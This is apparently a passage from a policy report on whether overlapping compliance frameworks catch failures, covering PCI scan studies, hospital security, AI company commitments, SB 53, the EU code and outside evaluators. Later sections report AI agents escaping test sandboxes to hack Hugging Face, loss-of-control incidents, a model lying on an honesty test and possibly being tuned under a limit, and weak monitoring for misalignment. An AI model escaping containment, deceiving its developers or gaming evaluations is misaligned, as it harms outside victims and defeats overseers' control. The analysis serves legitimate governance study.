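More seriously, the reasoning is partly circular. The researchers used breaches to form the groups, called the worse group "symbolic", and then reported that symbolic adopters had more breaches. They never observed whether staff used the technology. They also counted a breach at a parent company as a breach at all of its hospitals, which gave them 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010. An earlier study that didn't count this way found 234. The results would look much the same if the "symbolic" hospitals were simply easier targets or belonged to a few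 unlucky chains.

Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, grouped 243 hospitals by how mature their security operations were. Compliance significantly improved security at the immature hospitals but had no effect at the mature ones. This suggests that organizations new to security learn the basics from their first framework and have less to learn from later ones, although the researchers didn't test a second framework. They also relied on hospitals' own judgments of how compliant they were, which hospitals with weak security might get wrong.

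The same researchers later studied a federal program that encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic health records and protect the data in them. To qualify, a hospital had to attest that it met certain standards. Kwon and Johnson, in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that hadn't, and compared how their breaches changed:

| Type of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
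|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidental, by staff | More | Fewer |
| Deliberate, by staff | No link | No link |

A single count of breaches would have hidden most of this. The early rise in accidents could come from staff still learning new software, or from hospitals noticing leaks they used to miss. Matching also can't rule out that hospitals attested when they were already improving security for other reasons.

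### How good is the check behind a certificate?

A certificate is unlikely to prevent failures if the inspection behind it doesn't find them. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested the inspections that most online shops undergo to meet the card industry's security standard. Only merchants with more than a million transactions a year may need an on-site audit. The rest fill in a questionnaire and pay for an automated scan every three months.

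The researchers built a working online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six services, fixed only what each service required, and had the shop rescanned until that service certified it.

| Scanning service | Approved by the card industry | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
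| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still sent sensitive information, such as login details, without encryption. Some found serious flaws and passed the shop anyway. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the industry's guidelines, but only two required a fix.

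The results also fit the prediction that similar checks miss the same things. The best service found 21 flaws, and the other five together found only one more. If the services had missed flaws independently, all six together would have missed about half a flaw on average. They missed seven, all of which the card standard requires shops to fix. The service that found the one extra flaw rated it as minor and didn't require the shop to fix it, so paying for all six services instead of just the best one would have improved the shop's security very little.

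Scanners 1 and 4 gave identical results because one runs on the other's technology. One cost $2,995 a year and the other $495, so a shop that bought both would have paid $3,490 a year for the same scan twice. Its owner would have had two certificates from approved companies and no obvious way to tell that the scans were duplicates.

General website scanners helped somewhat more. Rahaman and colleagues ran four of them on the seven flaws that the card scanners had missed. Two free, open-source scanners each found a different one, while two commercial scanners found none. The remaining five flaws are probably hard to detect from outside. The test used one shop with flaws that the researchers chose, so the exact numbers would differ elsewhere.

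The researchers then ran 17 harmless tests on 1,203 real websites that take card payments, and found that 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This figure depends a good deal on one test, which 760 sites failed because they didn't verify scripts loaded from elsewhere. But 520 sites (43%) had two or more disqualifying flaws, so at least that many would have failed without that test.

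The main weakness is that the researchers assumed the sites were certified, because banks require it, without checking each one. They also counted flaws but not how many sites were breached. The study is therefore good evidence that the scans are poor, but it can't show how many breaches better scans would prevent.

### Certificates against ISO/IEC 27001

The closest precedent for certifying AI management under ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO/IEC 27001, an older standard for managing information security. Tens of thousands of organizations are certified to it, but there is little evidence on whether they have fewer breaches. Gandal and colleagues mention Toftegaard's 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, which found that certification had mixed effects on technical security.

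Researchers have more often studied share prices, with conflicting results. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and found that share prices rose more than expected. *The stock market impact of information security* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) studied the same question with an international sample and, according to Gandal and colleagues, found a negative reaction. A rise could mean that investors expect the certificate to win contracts, whether or not it prevents breaches.

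Claims from the certification industry are weaker still. *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches*, published by the certifier PECB, covers 2014 and 2015. By its own figures, only about 24,000 companies worldwide held the certificate. If one large company in 50 were certified and the certificate made no difference, a list of 20 large breaches would still contain no certified company about two-thirds of the time.

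A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organizations across 40 major breaches, but a sample of breaches can't show how often either kind of organization avoids one. Mirtsch and colleagues (2021) surveyed 125 German companies, all of them certified, so their survey has no uncertified companies for comparison. A useful study would start before certification, follow organizations that get certified and similar ones that don't, and count the breaches in both groups.

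### The effect of one more framework

These studies measure the effects of a single regime, or how seriously organizations adopt it. None compares failures among similar organizations under one, two and three separate regimes. That comparison is the main one missing, because without it nobody can say whether a company's third or fourth framework prevents enough harm to justify its cost.

Two studies come fairly close. *Internal control and financial reporting quality of small firms* (2020) follows small American companies as the layers of Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. Section 302, which requires executives to vouch for their company's reports, applied from 2002, and managers' assessments of internal controls followed in 2007. A few companies also volunteered for an auditor's check between 2004 and 2010, and some later dropped it. But companies that volunteer for this check probably differ from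 those that don't. All three layers also belong to one law, so the study wouldn't show how hard it is to reconcile different definitions, deadlines and inspectors.

The other study is about hospitals that join networks for exchanging patient records. Temple University's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* summarizes this work by Sunil Wattal and colleagues, which covered more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015. Joining a network cut the likelihood of a breach by 35%, and the reduction was larger in states with their own security laws for such networks. Hospitals in those states had to follow both state and federal rules, so the additional rules may have helped. But these states may also supervise hospitals more closely in other ways, which could explain the larger reduction.

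A randomized trial could provide much better evidence, and regulators could run it without imposing a new framework. Suppose 400 companies already undergo two security audits a year under two regimes. The regulators randomly choose half of them to need only one audit a year for two years, which both regulators accept. The other half carry on as before. Random selection should make the companies in the two groups similar, on average, in size, carefulness and attractiveness to attackers, which the studies of hospitals and Israeli companies couldn't guarantee.

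If 10% of companies have a serious incident each year, a trial that counted real incidents would need about 3,200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. A trial that used planted faults would need far fewer companies. An outside team could plant 20 harmless faults in each company, such as an account that should have been closed, and record how many the staff find. To tell a detection rate of 80% from one of 85%, the team would need about 900 faults in each group, or 45 companies, if each fault were an independent test. Faults in the same company wouldn't be independent, because a weak security team would miss many of them. With a moderate correlation (0.15), the trial would need about 175 companies in each group.

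The companies would also record the hours that staff spend on audits. Together, the two measures would help to separate duplication from useful redundancy:

| Companies with one audit, compared with two | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer hours, same share of faults found | The second audit was duplication |
| Fewer hours, fewer faults found | The second audit was useful redundancy |
| Fewer hours, more faults found | The second audit took time away from security |
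| About the same hours | The burden came mostly from one regime, or from work that the companies would do anyway |

This trial would measure the value of a second audit of much the same controls, but not the value of a framework that covers a new risk. To measure that, researchers could compare states that adopt similar AI rules in different years. They could plant faults related to the new risk at companies in all of these states, before and after each law takes effect. Companies that operate in only one state would give the cleanest comparison, because national companies may change their procedures everywhere as soon as the first law takes effect.

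Neither design would work well for frontier AI developers, because there are too few of them. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and most of them face much the same frameworks. Researchers could instead plant faults within each company before and after a new outside auditor arrives, to see what the auditor adds.

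## Checks of what AI companies do under their commitments and the law

There are too few frontier developers to compare in large groups, but researchers can compare each company's conduct with what it promised. Most of their evidence comes from what the company chose to publish. A company that publishes nothing about its security may have poor security, or it may have good reasons not to disclose it. Missing disclosure is therefore much weaker evidence than a proven breach of a commitment. So far, outsiders have found many missing disclosures and very few proven breaches.

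### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, long before the Accord, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept these commitments. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and the whole team settled disagreements.

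The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30, and Apple, the last to sign, did worst with four. Before any discussion, the two scorers agreed on 76% of the decisions, but they would have agreed on half by chance if each answered yes about 53% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa would then be only about 0.5, compared with 0.85 for the two researchers who matched attack methods to security tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For example, the companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy", and it is hard to think of an action that would clearly break that promise.

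The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 got zero on all three indicators, which were security practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that can't be right, because only five companies scored anything and none met more than two of the three indicators.)

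A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. Some of the 11 companies also do little model development of their own. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three indicators, so some disclosure is possible. The 17% fairly measures how much outsiders could verify, but it doesn't show how well the companies guarded their weights.

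High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content, but half of them got full marks without developing any audio or image models. The eight that did develop such models averaged 84%.

The scores for sharing information are a better illustration of box-ticking:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
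| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

Every company earned the first point by joining a consortium that a US government institute had set up. Joining takes little effort and is easy to prove, unlike telling the government about a flaw in an unreleased model.

These scores don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. But the members include the largest developers, which may have had these practices anyway. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so there is no earlier measurement to compare the scores with.

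### Trackers of the Seoul promises, and a report card

At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies with danger thresholds and to follow them. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise by the February 2025 deadline. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the group's research, describes xAI's first draft as largely placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August 2025, six months after the deadline. The promise was voluntary, but anyone could verify that xAI had broken it because both the deadline and the document were public.

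By 2026, criticism had shifted from missing safety policies to weak ones. In the latest broad comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety policies alone ranged from B- to F. According to the institute, even the fuller policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

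The index counts the Seoul commitments and the EU code among its 37 indicators, but its overall grades also reflect benchmark results, military work and lobbying, so they don't measure compliance alone. Companies can gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. The graders chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the graders disagreed.

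The institute also remarks that Mistral came last although it is European and the EU leads in regulating AI safety. Mistral's rank is poor evidence that EU law doesn't work, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in operation longer than any of the frontier laws. Since July 2023 it has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and to publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects people from one race or gender category divided by the highest rate for any category. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so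 an employer that publishes a low ratio can still comply.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer may conclude that its recruiters, not its software, make the real decisions, and then publish nothing. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or falls outside it.

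The state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, later reviewed the city's enforcement. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 cases of potential non-compliance, where the city's consumer protection agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticized its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

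The 17 cases are potential violations, and some might not be upheld at a hearing. Even so, they are good evidence for useful redundancy, because a second team checked the same companies using its own method and found far more potential violations. The comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, also gives a reason for the city's poor results. The agency had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer hadn't disclosed its use of AI or posted an audit. The city was relying on disclosure by the employers it was meant to check, so a second city agency that searched the same websites would probably have missed the same violations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve its enforcement.

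### Disputed cases in California

No regulator or court appears to have found a developer in breach of SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. The public evidence is mainly accusations and replies.

The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation in February 2026, after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and that its policy required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" but said that the group had misread it, and that the model needed the safeguards only if it could also work on its own for long periods.

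Gallagher reports that OpenAI has no robust way to test for that ability, and that two outside commentators, one of them a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the original wording clear. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the policy is weak because a safeguard depends on a measurement that OpenAI can't make reliably. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own policy, so the legal question is what OpenAI meant by its own wording.

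Google's disputed case concerns a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, also from February 2026. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". When Gallagher's group asked for them, Google said that the mode ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had run further tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing the new Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the group suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model. If Google did run the extra tests, the failure was one of disclosure, but outsiders cannot check whether it ran them.

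No one disputes the numbers in xAI's case. Its August 2025 policy barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later, before SB 53 was in force, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. xAI may have made its model more honest, or it may have trained it to score just under the limit, which is a common problem with numerical targets.

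There is also some evidence of a company acting on its policy. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on a model called Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place, because the model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. Such policies are meant to lead to this kind of pause. But only OpenAI's account is public, and OpenAI had other reasons to be careful because its agents had recently hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

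California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that hack on November 16. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, but none under SB 53. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) gives the probable reason in its title. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack caused neither.

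The older law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The state would have to prove 200 violations by each defendant to reach $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for a single violation. But it could also win an order forcing OpenAI to change its practices.

According to Xinhua, the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, anyone who relied on public disclosures missed about two-thirds of the incidents. SB 53 requires confidential reports of certain serious incidents but no public list of the rest, so leaving incidents out of public disclosures doesn't by itself violate the law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out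 over a problem every major developer had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. The court has not yet tested either side's account.

Outsiders won't be able to check the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary, without company names. State officials may know much more. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions that the state is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

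### Compliance with the EU code

Even less is public about the EU code. Its signatories send their safety policies and a report on each model to the AI Office, and outsiders see at most a summary. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both choices are allowed, because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

Reuters reported on December 4, 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, as soon as that month over the hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers the tests involved. If they are right, an investigation could show a gap in the law even if it finds that neither company broke it.

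### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves outside inspection, but the company chooses much of what the auditor inspects. It first defines which of its units and AI systems the certificate will cover. A developer could include the chatbot it sells to businesses and leave out its research on unreleased models, and a customer who saw only the certifier's logo wouldn't know the research was excluded.

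Within that scope, the auditor checks the company's management of AI against the standard, which lists 38 controls. The company decides which controls it needs and writes down why it left out any others. The auditor reads these documents, interviews staff and samples records. After that, auditors normally return every year and repeat the full assessment every third year.

The auditor doesn't test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The standard sets no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model, and leaves the company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose a developer's criteria allow it to release a model that gives novices modest help with a biological weapon. An auditor should object if staff never ran the assessment or ignored the result, but overruling the criteria isn't normally part of the auditor's job. The certificate is therefore useful evidence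 about ordinary neglect, such as having nobody in charge of incidents, but weak evidence about the decisions in the disputes over OpenAI's and xAI's models, which were about where the company had set its limits.

### Laws that rely on the company's own document

SB 53 works in a similar way. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require outside assessments, so a company could comply by describing a very limited use of outside assessors.

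Several of the law's other duties also concern the developer's framework. When a developer releases a model, it must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments required by its framework. It also must not make materially misleading statements about whether it follows the framework.

The EU code also lets a signatory set its own risk tiers, and the signatory writes the report justifying the model's release. But EU rules go further than SB 53 in two ways. The code generally requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The AI Act also requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of what their own documents contain. The AI Office can therefore object that a company's standard is too low, while California can mostly object that a company did not follow its own standard.

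Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for producing "disclosure of intent" but not verified compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the design. It argues that companies have most of the expertise and that legislators who set detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones, so the law should first generate evidence and let government bodies check it. I think this plan is reasonable, but it depends on those bodies checking the evidence well, and Singer and colleagues write that California has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

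Adding similar laws wouldn't solve this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that passed were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer operating in all three states has three regulators who will largely start from the same company policy.

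That makes the policy a possible source of common-cause failure. Suppose a company sets its thresholds so high that one dangerous model in ten doesn't reach them. Three regulators and an ISO auditor who each check whether the company followed its policy will all pass that model, however careful they are. To catch it, somebody has to question the thresholds or test the model independently.

### When a company edits its policy

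In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a commitment made in earlier versions. The company had committed to pause development if a model reached a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, regardless of what its competitors did.

Anthropic's legal duties in California may not have changed in February. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Anthropic says the framework describes how it assesses and reduces risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that description is accurate, the promise to pause was never in the document that California enforces, so the state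 could not have held Anthropic to it even before February.

Other companies may use a single document for everything. If one of them removed a pause commitment, the effects on the other layers would differ:

| Layer | What happens after the edit |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and then has to follow the new version |
| EU code | The company must send the update to the AI Office, which can ask whether the remaining safeguards are adequate |
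| Seoul commitments | The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds still stands, but nobody enforces it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certificate remains valid if managers approved and recorded the change properly |

Only the EU code gives an authority a clear opportunity to object to the substance of the edit. The edit would not change the number of frameworks that apply to the company, nor would it change most crosswalks.

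Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force the company to stop while competitors carried on. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. But if a pledge to pause gives a company a reason to find its models harmless, the company might assess risks more honestly without it. The drawback is that an alarming assessment no longer has a fixed consequence.

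The same competitive pressure acts on every developer. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Four policies have therefore weakened, as one would expect if they share a cause. OpenAI's pause on Astra shows that a company can still stop without a firm pledge, but outsiders can't count on a company to do so.

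### The same few evaluators

The most obvious remedy is to use outside evaluators who see more than the published policy, and in late 2026 two companies gave such evaluators access on new terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

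| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each one |
| Who decides to publish | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank, but Anthropic can end the staff's access, which a bank can't do to its examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

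Because METR is present at both companies, the same blind spot in its methods could let a dangerous model through at both. METR can also compare the two companies and learn from one what to look for at the other. The checks on each company are no less independent of each other because METR is at both.

OpenAI's four assessors specialize in different methods. For example, Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people, while Goodfire studies what happens inside models. If all four examined the same risk, they might catch each other's misses much better than the card industry's scanners did. But each has its own agreed scope, and if those scopes don't overlap, only one assessor checks each subject, which leaves little redundancy.

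The pool of experts is also small. "Trust but Verify" has 13 authors, of whom one now works at the California office that receives incident reports, one at Anthropic and one at Transluce. A member of the paper's advisory group has joined OpenAI. This means that people with similar training and assumptions write the rules, advise the companies and run the checks. Such moves are to be expected in a young field and aren't evidence of bias.

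### What METR's review added

METR's *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic’s Risk Report* (October 2026) is the best public example so far of what an outsider can contribute. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

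The difference matters even though both parties rated the risk "low". If safeguards keep the risk low, a more capable model may still be safe, but a low rating that depends on the model's limited ability stops being reassuring as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a skilled, independent reviewer couldn't have discovered this from the published report alone.

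METR's review of Anthropic's evidence and reasoning supports the prediction that extra checks help most when they use different information. But it is only one case, and METR depended on Anthropic for much of that information. The review also did not find a dangerous model that Anthropic had missed.

A company's right to redact an evaluator's report can undo some of the benefit of giving the evaluator access. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on this point, and another evaluator can't check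 the reasoning without similar access.

### Auditors first, standards later

The White House Accord would extend outside audits to companies that have had fewer. Reuters' *Trump’s AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on December 3 that the six companies behind the accord had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

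Oddly, the companies have to choose their auditors a month before anyone knows which standards the audits will use. In financial control, by contrast, COSO had published its framework a decade before Sarbanes-Oxley made auditors test controls against it. Starting early gives auditors time to get to know a company, but if the standards turn out to need expertise that the auditors lack, the company will have to hire new ones or accept a weaker audit.

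Neither deadline determines whether the standards will reuse existing frameworks. The AI RMF and the safety policies that SB 53 already requires most of these companies to publish would be natural sources, and using either would reduce duplicated paperwork. However, if the standards only require a company to follow its own policy, any faults in that policy will limit the auditors, as they already limit the state regulators. A few specific requirements, such as a test that the auditor designs without the company's help, would add more protection than another general duty to manage risk.

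The Accord will also add more at some companies than at others. If Anthropic and OpenAI can nominate the evaluators they already have, it may change little there. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so an internal team and an outside auditor could make a real difference there. Compliance likewise helped hospitals with immature security more than those with mature security.

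Finding enough qualified auditors may be the harder problem. If each of the six companies had as many embedded staff as METR has at Anthropic, together they would need 36 people with rare skills by the end of the month. General audit firms could supply enough people, but their experience is mostly in checking records and controls, and they would probably rely more on what the companies tell them about their models.

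## Incidents where several frameworks applied

When a company that follows several frameworks has a serious failure, investigators can check which frameworks addressed it, whom the company had to tell, and whether one framework caught what another missed. Incidents also reveal facts that companies don't publish voluntarily, because victims, courts and legislators demand explanations.

### Target

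In September 2013 an assessor certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. Thieves got into its network that November. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts the loss at about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target reported costs of $248 million.

At least three sets of rules applied to the theft of customers' card numbers from Target, but they provided little redundancy. Sarbanes-Oxley protects the accuracy of a company's accounts, which a theft of card numbers need not affect. State data breach laws required Target to tell customers about the theft afterward. Of the three, only the card standard was meant to prevent the theft, so if Target or its assessor made a mistake in applying it, complying with the other two was unlikely to reveal the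 mistake.

The card standard did address part of the failure by requiring companies to monitor their networks for intruders, and Target had software that did so. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) examined the attack step by step. IBTimes UK reported that the committee's staff found no sign that Target had responded to warnings that someone was installing malicious software. Target also ignored warnings that showed how the thieves would get the data out. Another framework that required monitoring would have added nothing, because Target already had the software and didn't act on its warnings.

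A second weakness may have been a gap in the card standard itself. Within days of the breach, Target hired Verizon security experts to test its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), which obtained their confidential report, wrote that nothing would have stopped an intruder from reaching every cash register in every store. The standard at the time recommended separating card systems from the rest of the network but didn't require it, so the assessor may have had no grounds to fail Target on this point. Stevens and colleagues later found similar omissions in the standard.

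Target commissioned the test because it expected banks to sue for the cost of replacing customers' cards. The threat of a lawsuit led to a test that revealed more than the inspection for the certificate had, but only after the data had been stolen. Target learned of the theft only when the Justice Department alerted it, about two weeks after the theft began.

Digital Transactions noted that Target had joined a growing list of companies that passed their annual inspection and then reported a breach less than a year later. Because inspections are annual, almost any breach at a company that had passed would fit this description, so the timing is weak evidence against the inspections.

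### AI agents that escaped from tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had left the test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Few companies had more AI frameworks to follow. Both had published safety policies and signed the EU code, and both sold models in Europe and fell under SB 53.

None of those frameworks exposed OpenAI's case. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but SB 53 hadn't required it to report anything.

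At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the office also said that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The California State Assembly's analysis of the law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. A shorter, 24-hour deadline for alerting an authority applies only if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025).

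The fourth kind, which is less clear-cut, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law leaves out evaluations designed to elicit that behavior. This exemption is worded more narrowly than the general one for safety tests that news reports have described. A test of how well a model can hack isn't obviously designed to make it deceive its developer, so a company might have to report an agent that did so during such a test. California's officials evidently either read the law differently or thought the case didn't meet the other conditions.

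SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state summaries of those assessments. The state can receive these summaries and still not be told when an agent escapes. The victim of such an escape may have to disclose more than the developer does. If the agents had taken customers' personal data, California's data breach law could have required Hugging Face to tell those customers.

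State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nobody can test that claim, and Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, had an obvious interest in making it. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, and an auditor with a right to inspect OpenAI's test environment would have had a chance to find a weakness before the agents did.

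OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate afterward. They examined the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. As in METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, the investigators depended on the company under review for access. Their findings can help explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier.

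### Does EU law cover a model in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's hack probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. The model was unreleased, the test was internal, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

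The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) points out, but that exclusion may not apply here. An agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data about how a system performs. Both companies say they didn't mean to test their agents on outsiders. The text therefore seems to allow stricter rules for a planned trial than for an accident, which would be odd.

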